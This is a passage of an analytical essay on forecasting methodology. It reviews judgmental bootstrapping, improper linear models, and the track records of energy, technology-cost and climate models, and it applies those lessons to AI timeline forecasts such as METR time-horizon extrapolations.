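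Forecasters could reduce this problem by asking different people for different inputs. The review also recommends combining several people's estimates and breaking up the same question in more than one way. Lifland and Jurkovic used two breakdowns, but they supplied the inputs for both and applied the same research speedups. Similar dates from the two methods were therefore weaker support than similar dates from separate teams would have been.

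MacGregor and Armstrong suggested a way to choose between direct and decomposed estimates without knowing the true answer. Researchers would collect both kinds of estimate from about 20 people and choose the method on which people agree more closely. AI forecasters could easily run this test, but it can pick the wrong method. When people estimated the number of car accidents, the direct estimates agreed more closely than the decomposed ones but were typically too low by a factor of 93.

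## Models built from a judge's own answers

Judgmental bootstrapping is a stricter test than the decomposition experiments of whether a model can improve on a person's judgment. In those experiments, people had to supply new numbers for the parts of an estimate, whereas a bootstrapping model is built entirely from answers the person has already given. A researcher collects a judge's past predictions and the cues, or pieces of information, that the judge saw each time, then fits the equation that best reproduces the predictions and uses it in place of the judge. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

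Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades from their test scores. For the same difference in scores, the officer sometimes adds one point to the prediction and sometimes three, depending on mood and tiredness. If the officer adds two points on average, an equation fitted to those predictions always adds two. The researcher can fit the equation without knowing which predictions turned out to be right.

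### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested the method on psychiatric diagnosis. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected personality questionnaires from 861 patients whose diagnosis was clearly either neurosis or psychosis. He gave 29 clinical psychologists each patient's 11 scores, and they rated how psychotic the patient seemed. Goldberg fitted an equation with 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the ratings and the equations' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

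The typical psychologist's correlation was 0.28 and the typical equation's was 0.31. Of the 29 equations, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the equations were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

This refutes the broadest form of the repackaging objection, at least for repeated judgments. The equations contained no new data, yet they usually predicted better than the people whose answers they reproduced. But the improvement was small. Goldberg got a larger one by averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.35. An equation fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33.

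### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained these results with the lens model equation, which treats the judgment and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- *G* shows how well the judge's weights match the best weights. It is the correlation between the predictions of an equation fitted to the judgments and one fitted to the outcomes.
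- *R*ₑ shows how well a linear equation can predict the outcomes from the cues.
- *R*ₛ shows how well a linear equation can predict the judgments. It is below 1 if the judge is inconsistent, uses the cues in a more complicated way or knows something else about the case.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has valid knowledge that the linear equation misses.

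The fitted equation applies the judge's weights the same way every time, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. Setting *R*ₛ to 1 in the first term adds 0.072 to the correlation, and dropping the second term subtracts 0.046. The net gain is about 0.03, as Goldberg found.

Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the random variation, so *R*ₛ for the average was 0.89. Replacing the average with an equation gained only 0.036 and lost 0.052, so the equation did worse.

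The fitted equation still contains the judge's mistaken weights. With the best weights, *G* would be 1 and the accuracy would be 0.46. Making the typical psychologist consistent raised the correlation by 0.03, whereas correcting the weights as well would have raised it by another 0.15. Averaging judges may not correct the weights either. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of several judges' judgments will contain any misconception they share about a piece of information.

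Correlations are also unaffected by errors that shift every rating equally. If a psychologist rates every patient three steps too high, the correlation is the same as it would be without that error. A standard regression fitted to those ratings reproduces their average exactly, so its predictions will also be three steps too high on average.

### How large and how common the gain is

Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combines mathematical analysis with results from earlier studies. It concludes that bootstrapping will improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", so people can use it even when they have no outcomes to check it against.

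In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) analysed almost 320,000 judgments from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks. The journal version, published in 2008 under the same title, covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, the judges' average correlation with the outcomes was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for equations fitted to their judgments. On average, *G* was 0.81, *R*ₑ was 0.79, *R*ₛ was 0.80 and *C* was 0.05.

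The gain of 0.09 is three times Goldberg's, but it may be too high. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the equations' accuracy as *G* · *R*ₑ instead of testing them on new cases. They also assumed that *C* was zero in many laboratory experiments that hadn't reported it. They think this assumption probably explains why the equations had a larger advantage in the laboratory than in the field.

Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, report a similar pattern from a smaller review. Bootstrapping was more accurate than unaided judgment in eight of 11 comparisons, made no difference in two and was slightly worse in one. It typically reduced error by about 6%. In the comparison where it did worse, the experts had relied heavily on a variable that didn't predict the outcome. The equation applies a bad rule every time, even in cases where the expert would have departed from it.

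### Equal and random weights

One possible explanation for bootstrapping's success is that the equation captures an expert's knowledge of how much each cue matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested this by comparing fitted equations with what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not optimised to predict the outcome. The weights may be equal, random, chosen by intuition or derived from a judge's past answers.

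Dawes and his colleague Corrigan reanalysed five studies. For each study, they generated 10,000 sets of weights that were random except for their signs, which they chose so that each cue counted in the right direction. They also tested equal weights, after putting the cues on a common scale. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to the outcomes in one part of the data and tested on another.

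| What people predicted | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
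| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

In all five studies, the equations fitted to judges were more accurate than the judges themselves. But random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, and equal weights did better, so the judges' own weights contributed little. Exact weights often matter little because different weightings tend to rank cases similarly. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8.

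Equal weights can outperform weights fitted to outcomes when data are scarce. According to Dawes, fitted weights predict new cases more accurately only once there are about 15 to 20 observations per cue.

The experts still chose the cues and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes argued that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the recorded features predicted survival.

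### When the judge knows more than the cues

A judge can outperform a fitted equation by using valid knowledge that isn't in the cues. In the tasks with more than three cues that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the average correlation was 0.62 for judges who had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 for judges who were given them. The average *C* was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The equations' advantage was smaller for experts and for people who could learn from repeated attempts, but it remained in every group Karelaia and Hogarth compared.

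Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping, and it is doubtful. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the equations fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the equations were more accurate than the officers they came from. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

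Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies of forecasters who combined judgment with statistics. They concluded that judgment is mainly useful when experts know about recent or coming changes that the data don't yet reflect. A manager who has decided to stop marketing a product, for example, has good reason to forecast sales below the past trend. They also warned that forecasters who want a particular outcome are likely to make a statistical forecast worse.

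### What carries over to AI timelines

These studies don't directly test the AI models, because Cotra, Davidson and Lifland chose their equations and inputs instead of fitting them to their own past forecasts. A bootstrapped model of an AI forecaster would also be hard to build. The method cancels out random variation in a judge's answers by using many similar cases, and the arrival of transformative AI is a single case.

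A researcher could avoid this problem by using imaginary cases, which Green and Armstrong prefer because the researcher can vary each cue separately. A forecaster might consider fifty possible worlds with different time horizons, doubling times and growth in computation, and give a median date for each. An equation fitted to these dates would show how much weight the forecaster gives each cue and which answers don't fit the general pattern.

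Fitting a model to a forecaster's own answers wouldn't show whether the forecaster's weights are any good. Researchers can fit a bootstrapped model without knowing the outcomes, but they had to test such models on questions with known answers to establish that they work. Experts also need feedback to learn which cues matter. Green and Armstrong write that unaided judgment can be useful when experts make many forecasts about similar, well-understood situations and find out how they did. AI forecasters can get feedback on next year's benchmark scores, but nobody has had any on the arrival of transformative AI. If a forecaster's weights are unrelated to what determines the date, *G* is zero, and so is the model's accuracy, *G* · *R*ₑ, however consistently the equation applies those weights.

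Dawes's finding that rough weights are often good enough doesn't carry over to AI forecasting either. It depends on knowing whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction, and for AI even that can be in dispute. Davidson and one of his critics, for example, disagreed about whether a slower takeoff implies that AGI arrives earlier. The finding also concerns ranking many cases, whereas a timeline forecast has to get the number right for a single case. If *X* is 3 and *Y* is 0, then *X* + 2*Y* gives 3 and 2*X* + *Y* gives 6. Two formulas that rank a thousand students similarly can therefore differ by a factor of two on one student, which would be a large difference if the numbers were years until transformative AI.

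Bootstrapping can still reduce random variation, but this may do little for the accuracy of a single date. Suppose a forecaster's dates are 36 months too late on average and also vary at random by about 12 months. The typical error is

√(36² + 12²) ≈ 38 months

and removing all the random variation reduces it only to 36.

Random variation in judgment matters much more when a forecaster updates repeatedly, because it can hide the effect of new evidence. People can be inconsistent even about familiar work. Green and Armstrong describe seven software professionals who estimated the effort for six projects, then estimated it again at least a month later. The median difference between the two estimates was 50%.

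Suppose the AI forecaster thinks a milestone is 12 doublings away, and new data lower the estimated doubling time from 4.5 months to 4. The expected wait should fall from 54 months to 48. But if each holistic estimate varies independently by about 12 months, the difference between two estimates will typically vary by 12 × √2, or about 17 months, so a reader couldn't reliably detect a six-month change. A forecaster who applies the same equation both times will report a change of exactly six months, even if both dates are wrong by years.

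This is a good reason to keep a model fixed between updates, or at least to rerun the old version alongside the new one. The AI Futures forecasters' breakdown of the five-year delay in their forecast served the same purpose. It showed how little of the change came from new measurements, which readers could not have learned from the old and new dates alone.

A fixed equation removes variation in the forecaster's judgment but not errors in the data. For example, when METR adopted its new set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time fell by 34 days. For a milestone ten doublings away, that change would have made an equation's forecast about 11 months earlier, even though AI had not suddenly improved.

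Forecasters also need to be free to depart from the equation. A new training method, a law or a shortage of chips could make past trends a poor guide, and a forecaster might know about it before it affects any measurement. Lifland's allowance for shortages of training data was one such adjustment. If forecasters publish these adjustments separately at every update, others can see whether a new forecast comes from new data or from a change in judgment.

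## How long-range energy and technology models have performed against experts

Fitted equations do well on repeated judgments whose outcomes people soon learn. AI timelines models forecast years or decades ahead, and their nearest equivalents with known outcomes are models that forecast energy use, technology costs and global warming. Some evaluators have compared these models directly with experts, while others have compared them only with what happened, which can still show where the errors came from.

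Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's core assumptions mattered more to its accuracy than its method, and that forecasters often kept using outdated assumptions. If the same is true of AI forecasts, forecasters shouldn't expect a model to be much more accurate than a holistic estimate based on the same assumptions.

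### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

Many energy forecasts made in the 1960s and 1970s ran to 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares them with the 103 exajoules of energy that the United States used that year. Actual use was at the very bottom of the range in a government review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The table shows four of the forecasts the paper discusses.

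| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West, before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

Dupree and West made the last official forecast before the embargo. They assumed that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. At that rate, it would have grown 2.7-fold over the 28 years from 1972. It actually grew by about 1.2% a year, or 1.4-fold. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades, but this stopped after the embargo drew attention to efficiency. Dupree's revision took account of higher prices and new policies, but most of the error remained.

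Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast failed instead because of a structural error: their model did not properly allow for technology becoming more efficient. The model was econometric, meaning a set of equations fitted to past data on prices, income and energy use. Their price assumptions, about $25 for a barrel of oil and 6 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2000 dollars, turned out to be about right. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type give the correct consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

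The model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had a similar problem. It assumed fixed stocks of fossil fuel with no substitutes, so it was bound to predict trouble as the stocks ran down. When analysts added innovation and substitution, the model no longer tended towards collapse.

Some forecasts were accurate only because their errors cancelled out. The 1963 forecast by Resources for the Future, a research organisation, was almost exactly right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and then much more slowly after the embargo. Anyone who scored it in 1980 would have thought the method was excellent, but its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high.

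Amory Lovins, a physicist who argued for efficiency and renewable energy, got total energy use for 2000 almost exactly right. But his scenario had no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country used. It also had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7% a year. He had meant to show that a low-energy future was possible.

Other experts' opinions of the Lovins study were a poor guide to its accuracy. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave its analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those more concerned about the environment gave it an A−. Approval from people who already agree with a model's conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

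Craig and colleagues found no evidence that complex models were more accurate than simple ones, and cited Keepin's hand calculation from the IIASA dispute as a warning. They also described a review of electricity companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods did no better than trend extrapolation and judgment.

But simple forecasts could also be badly wrong. In the 1960s, Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of America's energy used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year. If that had continued, the share would have reached 50% in 2000, but it was actually 33%. At the same rate, it would pass 100% in about 2027, which is impossible, so the growth had to slow at some point.

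Breaking demand into parts sometimes revealed a limit to its growth. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that demand from new air conditioners could not keep growing as before, and correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. The breakdown helped because it added information missing from the overall trend.

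An accurate forecast can still miss the most important events. The commission's forecasts from 1988 onwards were generally within 5% of California's peak demand, yet almost nobody foresaw the power shortages of 2000–2001. A dry winter, simultaneous power plant shutdowns, growing demand in neighbouring states and flawed market rules combined to cause the shortages.

### Cost trends and expert surveys

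Formal methods have done better at forecasting the cost of technologies. The two most common rules are a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = *a* · (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that battery costs fall 28% per doubling and production grows 60% a year. At these rates, cumulative production doubles about every 18 months, and the cost falls by about 20% a year. The two laws give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. They differ once growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts smaller cost reductions.

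*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) back-tested six proposed laws of technological progress on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore not confirmation, and averaging them would improve accuracy little.

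Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of Moore's law should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the average from *n* past yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. If the shocks have variance *σ*² and are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

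*σ*² · (*τ* + *τ*²/*n*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which has variance *σ*²/*n* and shifts the forecast in proportion to the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also allow for correlation between shocks, which this simpler formula leaves out.

Suppose the shocks are typically about 10% a year. The typical forecast error is then:

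| Past data | Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yearly changes | 10 | A factor of 1.6 |
| 10 yearly changes | 20 | A factor of 2.2 |
| 40 yearly changes | 20 | A factor of 1.7 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, uncertainty about the trend matters more than future shocks. Farmer and Lafond back-tested their method on 53 technologies and found that, after rescaling, errors followed roughly the same distribution across technologies and forecast lengths. Forecasters can therefore give a range whose reliability has been tested on past cases.

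In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared these laws with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible values and their probabilities. They scored both kinds of forecast against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

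The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because if both methods were equally good and the technologies were independent, the models would still be closer for at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Energy technologies also tend to become cheaper together, so six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated cases would. The researchers warned against concluding that models are better for all or most technologies.

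Both methods also underestimated progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector, so past trends understated it. Averaging the model and expert forecasts could not have removed this shared error.

Studies often find that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual values often fall outside experts' ranges. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind energy specialists, surveyed again in 2020, expected future costs to be about 50% lower than those predicted in 2015. They had learned from five years of falling costs, but their new ranges still look narrow. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential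 for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that they saw only a 10% chance of costs falling by more than 54–64% by 2050. Their low estimate was therefore roughly 30% below their central one, although the central forecast had just fallen by about 50%.

A curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts put the price of battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* argues for using Wright's law instead, because it fits the past data almost perfectly. However, a good fit to data the forecaster has already seen is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

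The same article projects a battery price of $27 in 2050. If each doubling cuts the price by 28%, falling from $100 to $27 takes four doublings, or less than six years if production keeps growing by 60% a year. The projection therefore makes sense only if growth slows sharply, and the size of that slowdown is another input that someone has to estimate.

Experts may be more useful when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its final cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each project needs customising. Researchers then use past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how quickly the new technology's cost will fall. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Wide ranges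 can overlap easily, so this doesn't prove the method is accurate, but it is promising for new technologies with no cost history.

### Why large energy models missed the fall in solar costs

Large models can do much worse than the simple laws inside them. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar power covering 2010 to 2020. They came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate.

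| | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

The average projection of solar power's cost was almost four times too high, and even the most optimistic was more than two and a half times too high. The modelling teams did not intend these projections as forecasts, but governments use such models to judge what climate policies will cost.

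Many of these models use Wright's law, but the problem came from limits that modellers added on how fast solar power could spread and how far its cost could fall. The models calculate the cheapest energy system, often assuming that future costs are known perfectly, so without limits their results might show solar plants being built impossibly fast. But nobody knew the right limits, and the ones modellers chose all made projected progress slower. Solar costs have since fallen below several of the supposed floors.

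Cotra made a similar adjustment when she slowed the measured rate of algorithmic progress, and it increased her error too. Still, Starr's electricity curve shows that forecasters shouldn't extend every trend indefinitely. A limit on a percentage follows from arithmetic, and researchers can observe when the market for air conditioners is saturated, but the floor on solar costs had no such support.

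Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law that has no cost floors and also predicts its own errors. In earlier back-tests on 50 technologies, researchers made about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the actual errors closely matched the predicted ones. The forecasts are not independent, because they average 120 per technology and many cover overlapping years, but they still provide far more evidence than six costs in a single year.

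Way and colleagues' back-tests of solar, wind and battery costs gave the method actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have known. The tests therefore show that the link between production and cost is reliable, but not that anyone could have predicted production. This advantage probably doesn't explain the method's success, because Moore's law doesn't need future production and is about as accurate in back-tests. A forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using Wright's law was also far more accurate than the large models' projections from that time.

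A more serious limitation is that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. Fossil fuel prices, adjusted for inflation, are close to where they were 140 years ago. Nuclear power has become more expensive, although the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1962 that its costs would fall. The good results for solar power and batteries come from a minority of technologies with a long record of improvement. A forecaster has to judge which group a new technology belongs to before there is much data.

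Applying the equation involves judgment even for an improving technology. *The structure of technological learning* looked at equipment for making hydrogen from water, for which forecasters can use one learning curve for the whole world or separate curves for different designs, regions and components. These choices can lead to materially different cost forecasts even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling.

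In a late 2025 review, *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) report that data-driven models did better than expert elicitation in the first comparisons, but call for tests on more data. They note that forecasters have underestimated renewable energy and overestimated nuclear power and carbon capture from burning plants. They also suggest that people are bad at predicting cumulative change, which could explain why experts underestimate technologies that improve steadily. They advise against making a numerical forecast when nobody can estimate the uncertainty reliably.

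*Clean technology cost projections* says that many of the cost figures energy modellers use are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

### Wrong emissions and wrong physics in climate models

A climate model can predict the wrong temperature because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated these two sources of error in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared each of 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with temperatures observed after its publication. These later temperatures are a better test than earlier ones because modellers sometimes adjust a model until it reproduces the past.

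They first compared the predicted and actual warming. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. They then compared the warming produced by a given amount of radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 · Δ*T* / Δ*F*

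Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the increase in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model predicted 1 °C of warming from 2 units of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.7 °C because forcing rose by only 1.4 units. The prediction was more than 40% too high, but the implied response is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the error came from the assumption about emissions rather than the physics.

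On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. These included five that had predicted the wrong temperature, among them two of the three scenarios that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. One projection from 1970 had predicted the temperature correctly but failed on this measure.

Several other models of the 1970s also got the temperature right partly through offsetting errors. They omitted the time the oceans take to warm up, which exaggerated the response, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Like the 1963 energy forecast, they show that a prediction can be correct despite two mistakes. Correcting only one mistake would have made the forecast less accurate.

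The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which does not hold when forcing changes suddenly. Hansen's third scenario, in which forcing stopped rising after 2000, failed both tests. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this mainly to the method, since the same model passed in the other two scenarios. A projection can also pass because the observations are too uncertain to rule it out.

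### Which results apply to AI timelines

Craig and colleagues borrow four conditions that a model must meet for its predictions to deserve high confidence. People must be able to observe what it describes and collect plenty of accurate data. The structure must stay the same over time and when conditions outside the model change. Long-range energy models fail the two conditions about structure. AI timelines models probably do too, and they have much less data. Evaluators of cost forecasts had known outcomes for dozens of technologies, whereas transformative AI has not yet arrived.

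The success of simple cost laws is most relevant to quantities that researchers already measure, such as the price of computation or the time horizon on METR's tasks. It is much less relevant to the time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer or the computation needed to train a transformative AI, because extending a trend more accurately doesn't show what level the trend has to reach.

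Farmer and Lafond's approach also gives a rough idea of how far ahead to trust a trend. Uncertainty about the trend's average pace becomes the main source of error once a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. METR's series begins in 2019, so if the average pace never changed, this would happen after about seven years. Since the pace may well have changed around 2024, forecasters who use only the newer data should expect it after two or three years.

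The repeated underestimates of solar power and batteries make it plausible that AI experts also underestimate steady exponential progress. The table gives a small comparison for 2026 between the median from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey and two simple extrapolations that start from METR's 90-minute record of 20 April.

| Forecast | Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
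| Expert panel's median | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 5.5 hours |

The experts' median matches METR's long-run trend almost exactly. Some experts may have extrapolated that trend, or the match could be a coincidence. Claude Mythos Preview came close to the median figure in May, so the faster trend looks likely to be more accurate, but this would be only one result for one measure. It would also be stronger evidence for a recent trend over an older one than for models over experts.

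Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Most of them predicted far too much American energy use for 2000 because they extended a trend that didn't continue, and people overestimated nuclear power for decades. Anyone who moves every AI forecast earlier because experts underestimated solar panels is assuming that AI will resemble solar panels more than nuclear power.

Hausfather and colleagues' method could also be applied to AI forecasting models that link progress to effective compute. Suppose a model predicts that effective compute will grow tenfold in a year and that the time horizon will double three times. If effective compute grows only fivefold, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, the model implies about 2.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles about 2.1 times, the forecast of compute growth was wrong but the link between compute and ability was accurate.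 If the horizon doubles three times anyway, the original forecast was right only because two errors cancelled out.

This test would be harder to run for AI than for the climate. Physicists can estimate forcing without using temperature data, but researchers estimate algorithmic progress partly from how well AI systems perform. Effective compute and ability are therefore not measured fully independently, and an error in one can make the link between them look better than it is. The test also can't check the estimated training requirement for transformative AI until a system is trained with close to that amount.

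Forecasts can also change what they predict. Craig and colleagues point out that a useful warning may turn out wrong because people acted on it. If governments slow AI development because of a forecast that AI will arrive in 2030, a later arrival wouldn't show that the model was bad. Evaluators could still rerun the model with the spending and computation that developers actually used, provided its equations were published.
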